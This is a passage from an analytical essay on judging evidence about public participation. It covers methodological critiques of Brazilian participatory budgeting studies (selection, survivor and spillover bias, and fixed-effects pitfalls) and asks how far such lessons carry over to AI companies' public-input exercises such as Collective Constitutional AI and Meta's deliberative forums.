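The evidence from drug trials is more mixed. The survey *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* included 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Part of that gap may reflect companies' good choices about which drugs to take into expensive trials. In animal research on statins, which lower cholesterol, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that studies without industry money measured larger benefits than those with it. Yet the written conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies and 21 of the 28 others,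 a difference that chance could just about explain.

As in psychotherapy, competent people running decent studies of participation can get results that lean towards what they believe, by enough to matter when the true effect is small. But the 1.31 figure shouldn't be used to correct a participatory budgeting result, because the fields differ too much and the size of the bias varies even within psychotherapy.

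### The case for insiders

Insiders can reasonably reply that outsiders often lack the knowledge to write these case studies. Only OpenAI's staff know which changes to the Model Spec were already under way when the public's answers came in, and a city's budget office knows which projects it quietly abandoned. Having a stake in the result also doesn't make an insider's finding false, and if the data are public and the analysis is right, it doesn't matter who did it.

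People committed to public participation also publish unwelcome results. The Scottish Government helped to pay for the Campbell review while it was promoting participatory budgeting, and Escobar worked for What Works Scotland, the body that funded the review. Escobar and Bua (2025) propose an agenda to increase the field's power to bring about change. Yet Escobar and his co-authors on the review concluded that rigorous evidence on health and wellbeing was scarce. The Scottish evaluators told their own client that councils were mostly distributing small grants and that participatory budgeting had become "loaded with intent and expectation". An adviser who had seen Meta's public forums from the inside wrote, in an article that The Living Library reposted, that the participants needed more power and the process more transparency. The adviser also disclosed a role in OpenAI's grant programme.

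Outsiders also have commitments, as Abiri's work shows. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) argues that Anthropic's experiment with public input proved the method technically feasible, but that a company's document cannot have democratic legitimacy. He has also proposed a rival scheme in which the public would help draft the documents that govern AI training. Having such a commitment is no reason to dismiss his argument or Anthropic's.

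Still, the case for insiders supports letting them collect and explain data, but not letting them decide whether the results are published. Spada and Ryan describe one compromise, from a European project called Empatia, which gave politicians a few months to prepare their response before evaluators released bad news. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* describes another, used in psychotherapy trials, in which supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own side. For AI, a company's policy staff could write the best specification they can, advocates of participation could run the best consultation they can, and a third party could compare the resulting models.

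### Who studies public input on AI

The main AI studies come from a small circle of organisations.

| Study | Who ran it | Who commissioned it | Who wrote and published the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the Collective Intelligence Project |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
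| Meta forum on generative AI, 2023 | Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team | Meta | The Stanford lab |
| Meta forum on AI agents, 2024 | Meta and the Stanford lab | Meta | The Stanford lab, with a joint announcement |
| Industry-wide forum on AI agents, 2025 | The Stanford lab and several technology companies | The companies and the lab together | The Stanford lab |

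A company with an interest in the result was involved in every one of these studies. The Meta forums are more independent than the first two studies, since Meta leaves the final report to Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. But the lab has a different kind of stake, because its director, James Fishkin, devised the deliberative poll and owns the trademark. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that worked on several of Meta's forums, explained its belief in deliberation while still piloting one of them, and said in *Who should make decisions regarding governance of a social media platform* that it was "proud to be partnering with Meta". None of this is hidden, to everyone's credit, but it is harder to see who paid whom. The lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* describes the first generative AI forum as a collaboration with Meta, which could mean anything from shared data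 to a large payment.

Malkin and Alnemr (2024), in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, examined this group of projects from outside the companies. They show that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all commissioned work based on deliberative democracy. They describe each project's commissioning context, remit, design and outcomes, then relate the projects to the wider aims of deliberative democracy. Their case studies can show what a company asked for and what it received, but not what it would have done otherwise. The publisher, the Global Citizens' Assembly Network, also has an interest in deliberation. *Constraining Participation* (2024) goes further and concludes that such projects may change how companies decide on a model's behaviour without much altering the balance of power between companies and the public.

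Outsiders have also noticed omissions. When Stanford published the results of an earlier Meta forum, Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2023) credited the organisers with including a control group, but noted that the briefing materials did not seem to be public and that neither Stanford nor Meta said what Meta might do with the results. Without the materials, a reader cannot judge whether they steered the participants.

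### Checks for a reader

A reader can ask these questions about any report on participation, whether it concerns infrastructure or AI. A bad answer is a reason to give the result less weight, but it doesn't prove the result wrong.

- Who chose the evaluator? Payment matters less if the payer has no choice of whom to pay. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, of the AI auditing institute AVERI, has raised the idea of a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". AVERI itself refuses cash from the leading AI companies but accepts credits for using their models.
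- What did the funder do besides pay? In a sample of 192 trials comparing statins, *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* found 95 that declared industry funding, of which only 20 described the sponsor's role.
- Could anyone have stopped or delayed publication? Look for a confidentiality agreement, and for pilots that the organisers mention once and never report.
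- Why this city, these participants or these prompts? "They volunteered" is an honest answer, but it limits what the result can show.
- Is there a pre-analysis plan, and does it say when data collection would end?
- What is the comparison, and would a critic of the programme have accepted it beforehand?
- Does the report say who lost out or what went wrong? Fifty-four meetings in Italy produced plenty of both, and a report on a large public forum that contains neither has probably left something out.
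- Can an outsider get the briefing materials, the questions and the data?
- Do the conclusions match the numbers? Read the results before the summary. In the statin studies on animals, the most enthusiastic conclusions did not come with the largest effects.

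## Comparing cities with and without participatory budgeting

Case studies have no control group, but Brazil offers a large one because only 169 of its 5,561 municipalities used participatory budgeting between 2001 and 2004. The best-known comparisons of municipalities with and without it use infant mortality, the number of babies per 1,000 who die before their first birthday. Brazil records this rate every year for every municipality, and it can fall within a few years when a city lays sewers or improves care in pregnancy.

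Mayors chose whether to adopt participatory budgeting, which complicates the comparison. In the invented example below, one group of cities adopts it in 1991 and the other never does.

| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 1986 | 1991 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities that adopt in 1991 | 46 | 40 | 33 |
| Cities that never adopt | 54 | 50 | 46 |

Suppose we also know that without the programme, the adopting cities would have kept improving at their old pace and reached 34 in 1996. The programme then saved one life per 1,000 births. But someone who compares only the two groups' 1996 rates would find a difference of 13 deaths per 1,000 births and credit all of it to the programme. A gap of 10 already existed in 1991, before the programme began, and the adopters' faster decline, which had also begun earlier, added another two.

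### What each method removes and leaves

The simplest remedy is a regression that controls for recorded differences between cities, such as income and population. If income accounts for six of the ten deaths in the starting gap, controlling for it shrinks the apparent effect from 13 to seven. The rest of the bias remains because it comes from differences nobody records, such as how determined a city's health secretary is. Controls can also remove part of the programme's real effect. If residents pay more tax because they trust the assemblies, holding the city's budget constant leaves out whatever the extra revenue achieved.

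Matching pairs each adopter with a non-adopter that resembles it and drops the unmatched cities. Researchers often match on a propensity score, which is a city's estimated probability of adopting, given its recorded characteristics. Matching matters in Brazil because few municipalities resemble the adopters. Ferreira studied municipal spending from 2000 to 2012 for a master's dissertation, *Efeitos da Experiência de Orçamento Participativo no Brasil* (2022), and found that 244 of 248 adopters were in the most populous quarter of municipalities. Matching keeps researchers from using farming villages to estimate what would have happened in São Paulo without participatory budgeting. Like control variables, it accounts only for characteristics that have been measured.

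Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. In the example, deaths fell by seven in the adopting cities and by four in the others, so the estimate is

(33 − 40) − (46 − 50) = −3.

The starting gap of ten has gone, and so has any improvement that all cities shared. The estimate is still three times the true effect, because the adopters were already improving faster. The method is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme. This is the parallel-trends assumption. In the notation used earlier, where Y(0) is a city's outcome without participation and D = 1 marks the adopters, it says that

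E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | D = 1] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | D = 0].

In the example, the left side is −6 and the right side is −4, and the gap of two is the remaining bias. No data can confirm the assumption, because the left side is a counterfactual. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before adoption, and here the figures for 1986 and 1991 would have given them reason to doubt the assumption. But the assumption can fail even if the earlier trends are parallel, for instance if a new mayor starts the assemblies and a vaccination drive in the same month.

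Fixed effects extend the idea to many cities and years. The usual regression is

Y = city effect + year effect + β × P + δ × X + error,

where Y is a city's infant mortality in a given year, P is 1 in years when the city uses participatory budgeting and 0 otherwise, and X stands for the control variables. The city effect absorbs everything about a city that never changes, such as its climate or a long tradition of good government. The year effect absorbs whatever happens to all cities at once. What remains is β, the average change in mortality that goes with having the programme. With two groups and two periods it equals the difference-in-differences estimate, and it has the same weakness: anything else that changed when the programme did ends up in β. (Adoption at different dates causes a further problem, which belongs with the spread of the practice.)

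The parallel-trends assumption may not hold in Brazil. When Ferreira compared adopters with all other municipalities, their spending trends already differed before adoption in every category he examined. After he matched municipalities on income, education and population, the earlier trends were parallel in every category except transport. He did not test trends in deaths.

### The early studies

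The World Bank's *Brazil* (2008) concluded that participatory budgeting had significant potential to reduce poverty in the long run, but that its effect on city finances was less evident. *Toward a more inclusive and effective participatory budget in Porto Alegre* (2008) suggests that finances could be affected because people who help decide how taxes are spent may be more willing to pay them. The political scientists Michael Touchton and Brian Wampler, whose own study appears below, later criticised the World Bank's models for leaving out a municipality's size, level of development, region and the influence of the Workers' Party, any of which could affect both the adoption of participatory budgeting and poverty.

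*Estimating the impact of participatory budget on observed outcomes* found less favorable results. There were signs that public education had become more efficient in adopting municipalities, but health services might have been getting worse. The paper suggested that interest groups had taken over the process and were extracting more from the city than the previous coalition had.

In *Voice, Votes, and Resources*, Boulding and Wampler (2010) compared cities that had adopted participatory budgeting with those that had not, using data from 1991 to 2000 on Brazil's 220 largest cities. Adopters spent a slightly higher share of their budgets on health and education, but there was little evidence that this improved any of several measures of well-being, apart from a small reduction in extreme poverty.

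### Gonçalves and the shrinking estimate

The most careful of these studies, Sónia Gonçalves's *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality* (2013), followed 3,650 areas from 1990 to 2004. Most of the areas are single municipalities. Where a municipality had split, Gonçalves recombined the pieces to keep the borders the same. In 228 areas, at least one municipality had used participatory budgeting for at least one four-year term.

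She ran the fixed-effects regression on all the areas, with controls for the mayor's party, the total budget and separate time trends for each state. To tighten the comparison, she then matched each adopter with the non-adopter closest to it in household income, or alternatively in education. In a separate analysis, she dropped the non-adopters and used only differences in when, and for how long, the adopters had the programme. This removes bias from differences between cities that adopt at some point and cities that never do, but not from whatever leads a city to adopt in one year rather than another.

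| Comparison | Share of budget spent on health and sanitation | Infant deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,650 areas | 3.3 points higher | 2 fewer |
| Adopters and areas with similar income | 2.0 points higher | 1 fewer |
| Adopters only | 1.2 points higher | 1 fewer |

The estimated effects shrink as the areas being compared become more alike. The spending estimate falls by almost two-thirds from the first row to the last, which suggests that much of the first figure was selection bias. The mortality estimates in the last two rows are significant only at a 10% threshold, looser than the usual 5%. Smaller samples alone would weaken the significance, so the drop in the size of the estimates is more informative. Her doctoral thesis, *Information and Accountability* (2010), estimated that mortality fell by one to four deaths per 1,000, while the journal article gives one to two, or 5 to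 10% of the 1990 rate.

In the early 1990s, the adopters were already richer, more urban and better educated than the other areas, and their life expectancy was 2.1 years higher. (The same table shows their infant mortality as 15.6 deaths per 1,000 higher, which is hard to reconcile with longer lives and is probably a misprint.) It isn't clear which way these differences bias the result. Over the following decade, the other areas caught up somewhat in life expectancy, income and schooling. If healthier cities had less room to improve, as Porto Alegre did, comparing changes would understate the programme's effect. Gonçalves allowed richer and poorer areas to follow different trends, and the estimate stayed at two deaths per 1,000. But she doesn't report the most useful check, which is whether mortality in the two groups moved in parallel before adoption.

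Cities that adopted participatory budgeting did extend their lead in the share of homes connected to a sewer, which supports her case. Assembly participants regularly ranked basic sanitation among their top priorities, and it could plausibly save infants from waterborne disease.

The extra spending seems too small to account for all of the difference in infant deaths. Gonçalves estimates that each additional percentage point of the budget spent on health and sanitation was associated with 0.04 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 in areas without participatory budgeting and 0.16 fewer in areas with it. Even at the higher rate, an extra 3.3 points would prevent about 0.5 deaths per 1,000, a quarter of the two deaths to be explained. Sewers take years to build and last for decades, so a regression of one year's deaths on the same year's spending will miss some of their benefit. Even so, most of the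 estimated effect comes from adopters having fewer deaths for the same spending. Gonçalves interprets this as a gain in efficiency, since residents who monitor a project get more out of it, but we would see the same pattern if the adopting cities were simply better run.

The studies also disagree about how adopting cities changed their spending. In Gonçalves's data, spending on housing and urban works fell, while Ferreira found small increases in the budget shares of both that category and health and sanitation, though the health result did not hold up in all of his checks. Part of the disagreement may come from how spending is classified. Gonçalves notes that cities usually record street paving under health and sanitation, because it accompanies the laying of sewers, whereas Ferreira counts it as urban works. Paving was very popular in the assemblies. In the 44 sets of official results that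 Ferreira collected from 23 municipalities, housing and urban works came first 38 times. If some of the increase in health and sanitation spending went to paving, the link between assemblies and infant health is less direct than the category's name suggests.

### Touchton and Wampler

Touchton and Wampler (2014), in *Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions*, extended the earlier database to cover 1989 to 2008 and all 253 cities with at least 100,000 residents. They formed about 1,100 pairs of city-years, one with the programme and one without, matched on population, wealth, politics and region. They report that adoption was associated with 6% more spending on health and sanitation, 8% more civil society organisations and 11% lower infant mortality.

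After matching, the study used a random-effects regression. Unlike fixed effects, this assumes that a city's lasting characteristics are unrelated to whether it adopted participatory budgeting. That assumption is disputed, and the study's own results give a reason to doubt it. Cities that had used the programme for less than four years had lower infant mortality than cities that never used it, but did not spend significantly more on health and sanitation. If the programme works mainly by redirecting money, mortality should not have fallen before spending rose. Better management could have reduced deaths sooner, or these cities may already have had fewer deaths before they adopted the programme.

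Touchton and Wampler addressed the problem in *Public engagement for public health* (2020), a six-page paper that the journal classes as comment or debate. They now preferred fixed effects, because participatory budgeting may have emerged first in cities where a commitment to universal health care had already reduced infant mortality. They still concluded that participatory budgeting substantially reduces infant mortality, and a different form of matching gave a similar result. This supports the earlier finding, because fixed effects remove differences between cities that stayed constant. However, they found no significant connection with hospital access or longevity. They also report an average infant mortality of 20.9 per 1,000, with a standard deviation of 23.4. Since the rate can't go below zero, a standard deviation larger than the average means that a few observations are extremely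 high, and the result may depend on them.

The studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. Boulding and Wampler studied fewer cities over a shorter period, when many programmes were only a few years old. They could easily have missed a true effect of one death per 1,000, so finding little evidence of an effect doesn't show that there was none. The later studies also extended into years when Brazil's economy boomed and new national programmes reached the poor, so the cities could differ in more ways.

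### The fall of almost 20%

*Brazil let its citizens make decisions about city budgets. Here's what happened* (Wampler and Touchton 2014), written for a general audience, says that infant mortality "drops by almost 20 percent" in municipalities that have used participatory budgeting for more than eight years. Readers will assume the comparison is with cities without participatory budgeting, because the preceding sentence is about those cities. The corresponding figure in the journal article is 19%, and it compares cities that had used the programme for eight years or more with cities that had used it for less than four. It does not measure a drop within the same cities.

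The number is also hard to trace, because the article does not show every step of the calculation. Touchton and Wampler say they calculated it from regressions that, in the published table, group cities by when they adopted participatory budgeting, not by how long they continued it. Compared with cities that never adopted it, the earliest group had 2.1 fewer deaths per 1,000 and the latest group had 0.5 fewer. The difference of 1.6 is about 6% of a typical rate of 26. The 11% figure has the same problem. The main regression shows 0.9 fewer deaths, which is 3 to 4% of the rates the article estimates for different kinds of city. Accounting for how one year's mortality affects the next raises the 0.9 to about 1.2, which is still far below 11% of those rates.

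Even if the arithmetic is right, eight years of use may be a sign of a healthy city rather than a cause of one. Mayors serve four-year terms, so a programme that lasts eight years has usually survived at least one election. Suppose 100 cities adopt a programme that does nothing at all. Half are well run and have 20 infant deaths per 1,000, while the other half are struggling and have 28. After eight years, 40 of the well-run cities and ten of the struggling ones still have the programme. The survivors average

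(40 × 20 + 10 × 28) / 50 = 21.6 deaths,

and the cities that dropped out average 26.4. Infant mortality is 18% lower among the survivors, though the programme never saved anybody. This is survivor bias. I chose the numbers to make the point, but the process they illustrate did occur.

In Ferreira's data, 167 of the 248 adopters abandoned the programme at some point. *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?*, which covers all municipalities from 1996 to 2016, found that the municipalities that kept it had more political continuity, larger budgets per head and more money for investment. A 2000 law that tightened municipal finance rules had left many mayors unable to build what residents had voted for, and people lost interest. *Political effects on the discontinuation of participatory budgeting in municipalities* also mentions tight budgets and low political returns. A city with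 money to invest can afford both to keep its assemblies and to build clinics.

The coding of the data can make this worse. Touchton and Wampler reset a city's score to zero when it dropped the programme, so a city that quit because of financial trouble counted as a non-user again. Fixed effects account for the part of the survivors' advantage that stays constant over time, but not the part that comes from budgets growing in some cities and shrinking in others. Discontinued programmes also create a bias in the opposite direction, because the sewers they built keep lowering mortality in cities that now count as non-users.

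A better analysis would follow every adopter from the year it adopted participatory budgeting, whether or not it continued. It would also compare the cities that continued with those that stopped, as they were at the start. If the cities that completed eight years already had 19% fewer deaths when they held their first assembly, the length of time they kept the program explains none of the difference.

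### What else could have saved the infants

The obvious alternative, as in Porto Alegre, is the Workers' Party and its commitment to the poor. Both main studies control for the mayor's party, and in her thesis Gonçalves found that her results held when she left out every municipality the party governed. Touchton and Wampler estimate infant mortality for four kinds of city:

| | With participatory budgeting | Without it |
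|---|---|---|
| Workers' Party mayor | 23 | 27 |
| Other mayor | 26 | 29 |

In both rows the cities with the programme do better, so the mayor's party alone can't explain the difference. The paper also reports that having a Workers' Party mayor and having the programme are only modestly correlated (0.29). A regression can therefore separate their effects, but the correlation doesn't show whether the adopters differed from other cities in ways that nobody recorded.

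Even among cities run by the same party, those that adopted participatory budgeting probably tended to have stronger finances and mayors with more freedom to spend. Of the 186 municipalities with Workers' Party mayors in the 2001–2004 term, only 78 used participatory budgeting. Gonçalves explains that the others typically had fragile finances or a mayor who had to govern in coalition with other parties.

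This makes local administrative capacity a stronger rival explanation than party. The spending figures also support this explanation. Touchton and Wampler estimate that cities with a Workers' Party mayor and participatory budgeting spent 812 reais per person a year on health and sanitation, against 234 in cities with a Workers' Party mayor but no participatory budgeting. They also report that the projects residents choose make up at most about 15% of a city's budget. Control over that share seems very unlikely to have more than tripled spending on health and sanitation. It is much more likely that the first group had more money or better access to federal funds. City fixed effects would remove a long-standing difference of this kind, but not the effect of a capable new team that reformed the clinics and opened the budget to the public in the same year.

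National health policy could also explain the difference between cities. From the mid-1990s, Brazil's Family Health Programme sent teams of doctors, nurses and community health workers into poor neighbourhoods. Municipalities chose whether and how fast to join, so a mayor who cared about health might have adopted it together with participatory budgeting. Gonçalves's controls for state trends would account for a state that promoted family health everywhere, but not for a single city that promoted it more than others in the state. The 2020 paper is the most useful here because it accounts for the programme directly.

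Bolsa Família, which pays cash to poor families, is a weaker alternative explanation for the earlier results because it began in 2003 and Gonçalves's data end in 2004. It matters more for Touchton and Wampler's study, which runs to 2008. When they added Bolsa Família to their model, it was associated with lower infant mortality, but the association with participatory budgeting remained statistically significant.

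A modest effect of about one death per 1,000 infants is credible because several methods give estimates in the same direction, residents did ask for sanitation, and the simplest version of the party explanation fails. An effect of zero is also credible, because every study relies on mayors who chose to adopt participatory budgeting, and none has a good measure of how well those mayors governed.

### Would close elections help?

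Economists' standard way to account for differences between mayors is to compare cities where a party's candidate barely won with cities where the same party's candidate barely lost. When a few dozen votes decide an election, which city gets that party's mayor is close to random. Brazil seems ideal for this method because it holds thousands of mayoral elections every four years, and Workers' Party mayors were far more likely to adopt participatory budgeting. In 2001–2004, 42% of municipalities with a Workers' Party mayor used it, compared with fewer than 2% of the others.

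Yet none of the seven national studies that Ferreira lists takes this approach. All of them use fixed effects, matching or both. One likely reason is that a close election randomises the mayor, not the budget process. Suppose a narrow win for the party raises the chance of adoption by 40 percentage points and lowers infant mortality by 0.4 deaths per 1,000. Dividing the fall in mortality by the rise in adoption gives one fewer death per 1,000 for each adoption, but only if the party's mayors affect infant mortality in no other way. A party that came to office to help the poor will have done many other things for them. The design would still be worth trying, because it would estimate the total effect of electing a Workers' Party mayor. If that effect were close to zero, the large estimates for participatory budgeting would look doubtful.

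### New York and Peru

In New York City, each council member decides whether to let residents allocate some of the district's capital funds. Districts opt in, as Brazilian cities do, and council members who favour participation may differ from the rest in other ways. Ferreira summarises two studies, one by Shybalkina and Bifulco and one by Calabrese and colleagues. Neither detected a shift of money towards poorer residents or more spending on health and education, but participating districts did move towards smaller urban infrastructure projects. These results concern spending, so they cover influence and behaviour but not welfare.

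The New York results are consistent with the Brazilian ones. Almost every home in New York already has a sewer connection, so residents had no reason to vote for sewers, and a few small projects could not have measurably changed infant mortality. Still, the comparison weakens any claim that participation by itself directs money to the poor. In many Brazilian cities, the rules gave extra weight to poor neighbourhoods, which could redistribute money even without assemblies.

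Results from Peru, where participatory budgeting is compulsory, are less favourable. Jaramillo and Alcázar, whose study Ferreira also summarises, found no improvement in sanitation, and most of the money went to roads and transport. Selection bias could explain why results are good where mayors volunteer but not where they are required to take part. Participation may also work only when the mayor wants it to, and these studies cannot tell which explanation is right.

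### Why the same comparison would be weaker for AI companies

Ranking AI companies by how much they consult the public, to see whether those that consult more have better models, would run into all the problems of the Brazilian comparison, with far less data to correct them. Gonçalves had 228 adopting areas and more than 3,400 others. Suppose there are six comparable AI developers and three of them consult the public. There are 20 ways to pick three companies from six, so if consultation made no difference and each trio were equally likely to be the one that consults, the three consulting companies would still take the top three places one time in 20. Even the clearest possible result would therefore not fall below the 5% threshold, before accounting for other differences between the companies.

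AI developers differ in almost everything, including staff, computing power, training data, customers and attitudes to risk. A researcher could match a Brazilian city with another of similar size and income, but Anthropic has no close equivalent that did not consult the public. Fixed effects would not help much either. They control for differences that stay the same from year to year, such as a city's climate and location, but a developer may change its data, training methods and safety tests with each new model, at the same time as it revises the behaviour specification.

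Companies also choose when to consult the public. One that does so after an embarrassing failure will probably do better the following year whatever the public says, because of regression to the mean and because its engineers are fixing the fault anyway. Companies choose the subject too, and a developer can limit the consultation to topics on which it was already prepared to change its model. A Brazilian mayor at least had to put forward streets and drains that residents could see for themselves.

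## What happens to the evidence when a practice spreads

The comparisons of Brazilian cities use a single code for participatory budgeting, which assumes that the practice was the same in every city and every year. But the practice changed as it spread, and so did both the group of cities using it and the comparison group. These changes can make a sound early study a poor guide to later programmes, and they can also bias the studies themselves.

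### What left Porto Alegre and what stayed behind

Porto Alegre reorganised its city government alongside its assemblies. Ganuza and Baiocchi (2012), in *The Power of Ambiguity*, describe how the city closed almost every other route for requesting public works, so residents could no longer get a street paved by knowing a councillor. A new department, placed above the others, coordinated the process, and every other department had to send staff to the meetings to help residents draft workable projects. Tax reforms roughly doubled the city's income over ten years.

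In 1996 a United Nations conference in Istanbul recognised participatory budgeting as a best practice. The version that spread afterwards was mostly a sequence of open meetings with fair rules. Descriptions of it left out Porto Alegre's tax reform, and promoters sometimes presented higher revenue as a result of the meetings. Anyone who used the city's record as evidence for the meetings alone was crediting them with the effects of the tax reform.

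Between 2000 and 2010, the number of participatory budgeting programmes in Europe grew from a handful to more than 200. Most required no change to the city's administration, and outside Spain most were only advisory. Peiruza-Parga, Balcells and colleagues (2026) report in *Between Resilience and Abandonment* that voting has since taken priority over consensus in Spain. In *Participatory budgeting as if emancipation mattered*, Baiocchi and Ganuza argue that the discussion usually spread without the power to act on it. Peru made participatory budgeting mandatory by law, so researchers there had no municipalities without it to use as a comparison. Even in Porto Alegre, Melgar found that later governments praised participatory budgeting while withdrawing money and political support from it, yet a study that recorded only whether a city had a programme would still have counted Porto Alegre as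 having one.

The practice can change greatly as it spreads, as it did in Russia. In *Participatory Governance, à la Russe*, Shkurko and Vukević trace what Russians call initiative budgeting to a programme that the World Bank and the Russian finance ministry launched in 2007. Residents enter projects in a competition for regional grants, the public votes, often online, and officials give final approval. Residents and businesses usually have to add at least 3% of the grant, and the municipality at least 5%. In a rival model inspired by Porto Alegre, committees of 20 to 50 residents drawn by lottery allocated up to 10% of a city's existing budget without contributing any money themselves. By 2019, about 15 cities had projects of this kind, while more than 70 regions ran initiative budgeting, which a federal law gave a legal basis in 2021.

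Early results are weak evidence about later copies that differ this much from the original. Suppose a programme that controls 15% of a city's budget prevents one infant death per 1,000 births. If the benefit is proportional to the money, a copy that controls 1% would prevent about 0.07 deaths per 1,000 births, too small an effect for any of the Brazilian studies to detect. Touchton and colleagues found that most of the evidence for gains in well-being comes from Brazil, where many programmes had substantial sums to spend.

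The same substitution can happen with public input on AI. A company that defends a ten-minute survey by citing what people learn in deliberative polls is crediting the survey with results it hasn't been shown to produce. OpenAI's 2025 exercise, for example, asked people to rank a model's responses, so we can learn little about it from findings about assemblies. Advocates can also make the reverse substitution. Landemore, who proposes a global citizens' assembly, cites Anthropic's 2023 experiment, in which participants voted on short statements online.

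### Why later adopters are different

The best record of adoption and abandonment is Paolo Spada's census of Brazilian cities, which he analyses in a chapter of *The Impacts of Democratic Innovations* (Jacquet, Ryan and colleagues, 2023). The figures below cover cities with more than 50,000 inhabitants.

| Mayoral term | Cities using it | Of these, cities that had just started or restarted | Cities that had dropped it since the previous term |
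|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–92 | 11 | 11 | n/a |
| 1993–96 | 29 | 22 | 4 |
| 1997–2000 | 62 | 45 | 12 |
| 2001–04 | 129 | 90 | 23 |
| 2005–08 | 119 | 54 | 64 |
| 2009–12 | 99 | 46 | 66 |

The total then fell to 55 in 2013–16 and to seven in 2017–20. Only four of the original 11 cities kept the programme for 20 years.

Later adopters were more likely to stop early. Of the 45 cities that started in 1997–2000, 18 (40%) had stopped by the next term, compared with 34 of the 54 (63%) that started in 2005–08. Over the same period, the share of longer-running programmes that cities dropped from one term to the next also rose, from 29% to 49%. The two increases are similar, so most of the change probably came from conditions that affected all the cities, such as the tighter finance rules, rather than from weaker commitment among later adopters.

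The evidence that motives changed is better. *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* estimates that having a Workers' Party mayor, rather than one from outside the left, raised a city's probability of having the programme by about 78 percentage points before 2003 and about 35 points after. *The Spread of Participatory Democracy in Brazil* (2005) attributes part of the growth to publicity from prizes awarded to adopting cities. Spada also summarises research showing that cities where auditors had exposed corruption were more likely to adopt the programme, apparently to signal a fresh start. Some programmes were façades, which Brazilians call *para inglês ver* ("for the English to see").

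Spada found that between 1993 and 2012, participatory budgeting slightly changed the pattern of spending, had no apparent effect on tax revenue, and made the mayor's party more likely to win re-election, which suggests that some mayors gained politically from it. The effects on spending and elections came mainly from the first four years. These results average good and bad programmes, so they don't show what the best ones can achieve. But a mayor deciding today whether to adopt participatory budgeting should expect results closer to those of recent adopters than to those of the pioneers.

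The first AI companies to consult the public did so voluntarily. Their results might not apply to companies that do it only to keep federal contracts, as some would under Frazier's plan. Those companies could do only what the rule strictly requires.

### When the comparison group joins in

Spillover is an effect of the treatment on units that were meant to serve as untreated comparisons. If the comparison cities copy part of the programme, then

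measured difference = effect of the full programme − effect of the partial copy.

Suppose the full programme raises residents' satisfaction by ten points, and the neighbouring cities copy only its public meetings and gain four. A study that compares the city with its neighbours will measure an effect of six points. If the neighbours copy the whole programme and also gain ten, the study will measure zero, even though every city is better off.

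Something like this probably happened in Brazil. *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* notes that as participatory budgeting slowed, other forms of participation spread, including policy councils that the federal government encouraged. Citizens might therefore still have helped shape health policy in a city without participatory budgeting. The census creates a smaller problem of the same kind. It counts a city only if it ran the programme for at least two years of a four-year term, so a city that tried it for one year counts as untreated.

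Spillover usually shrinks the measured effect, but it can also inflate it. Russian municipalities, for example, compete for regional grants. If one town wins a grant that would otherwise have gone to another, it gains a road and the other town goes without. Comparing the two towns would show a difference of one road, even though the programme added no roads to the region.

Among AI developers, it is even harder to find a comparison group unaffected by public input. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) placed the company's behaviour specification in the public domain, so anyone may reuse or adapt it. OpenAI also said that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some of the changes, but that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. Another developer could copy the changed passages without consulting anybody, and the licence doesn't require it to credit OpenAI.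 An evaluator would then classify that developer as having no public input, although its model partly followed rules that the public had influenced.

The same difficulty arises when companies share results openly. Companies that took part in the 2025 industry-wide forum all had access to its results, so none can serve as an untreated comparison for another. Rules can also spread without anyone copying a document, because text written by one company's model ends up on websites where other companies collect training data. Comparing two versions of a model inside one company avoids most of these problems, provided that neither version has already absorbed the public's suggestions.

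### When cities adopt at different dates

Many of the Brazilian studies used the regression with city and year effects described earlier, which economists call two-way fixed effects. Its estimates can be badly wrong when cities adopt at different dates and the programme's effect grows with time, because a city that has already adopted can end up in the control group.

In this invented example, the programme raises the share of homes with a sewer connection by two percentage points in its first term. Because pipes take time to lay, the total gain reaches eight points by the second term, with everything else unchanged.

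| Homes with a sewer connection (%) | Term 1 | Term 2 | Term 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A, adopts in term 2 | 60 | 62 | 68 |
| City B, adopts in term 3 | 50 | 50 | 52 |
| City C, adopts in term 3 | 40 | 40 | 42 |

Between terms 1 and 2, A gains two points while B and C stay where they were. The difference is +2, which is correct. Between terms 2 and 3, B and C adopt and gain two points each. The only city whose status doesn't change is A, so the regression treats A as the control. But A gained six points in that term because its own programme was maturing, and the difference is 2 − 6 = −4. In this example the regression estimate is the simple average of the two comparisons:

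β = (2 − 4) / 2 = −1.

The programme helped every city that used it. Across the four cases in which a city had it for a term, the average gain was (2 + 8 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 3.5 points, but the estimate is a loss of one point.

*Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) gives a similar example and calls the second kind of comparison "forbidden". Including a city that never adopts the programme reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If C stays at 40 throughout, the estimate becomes +2 when the true average is 4, because the regression gives A's eight-point gain a weight of zero. Clément de Chaisemartin and Xavier D'Haultfœuille showed in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) that early adopters are the most likely to receive negative weights. These cities also have the longest experience of the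 programme.

If effects fade, the estimate is too high instead. Suppose again that all three cities adopt, but A's two-point gain disappears in its second term. The estimate is then +3, twice the true average of 1.5. This is a real possibility for Brazil, where Spada found that the effects came mainly from the first four years.

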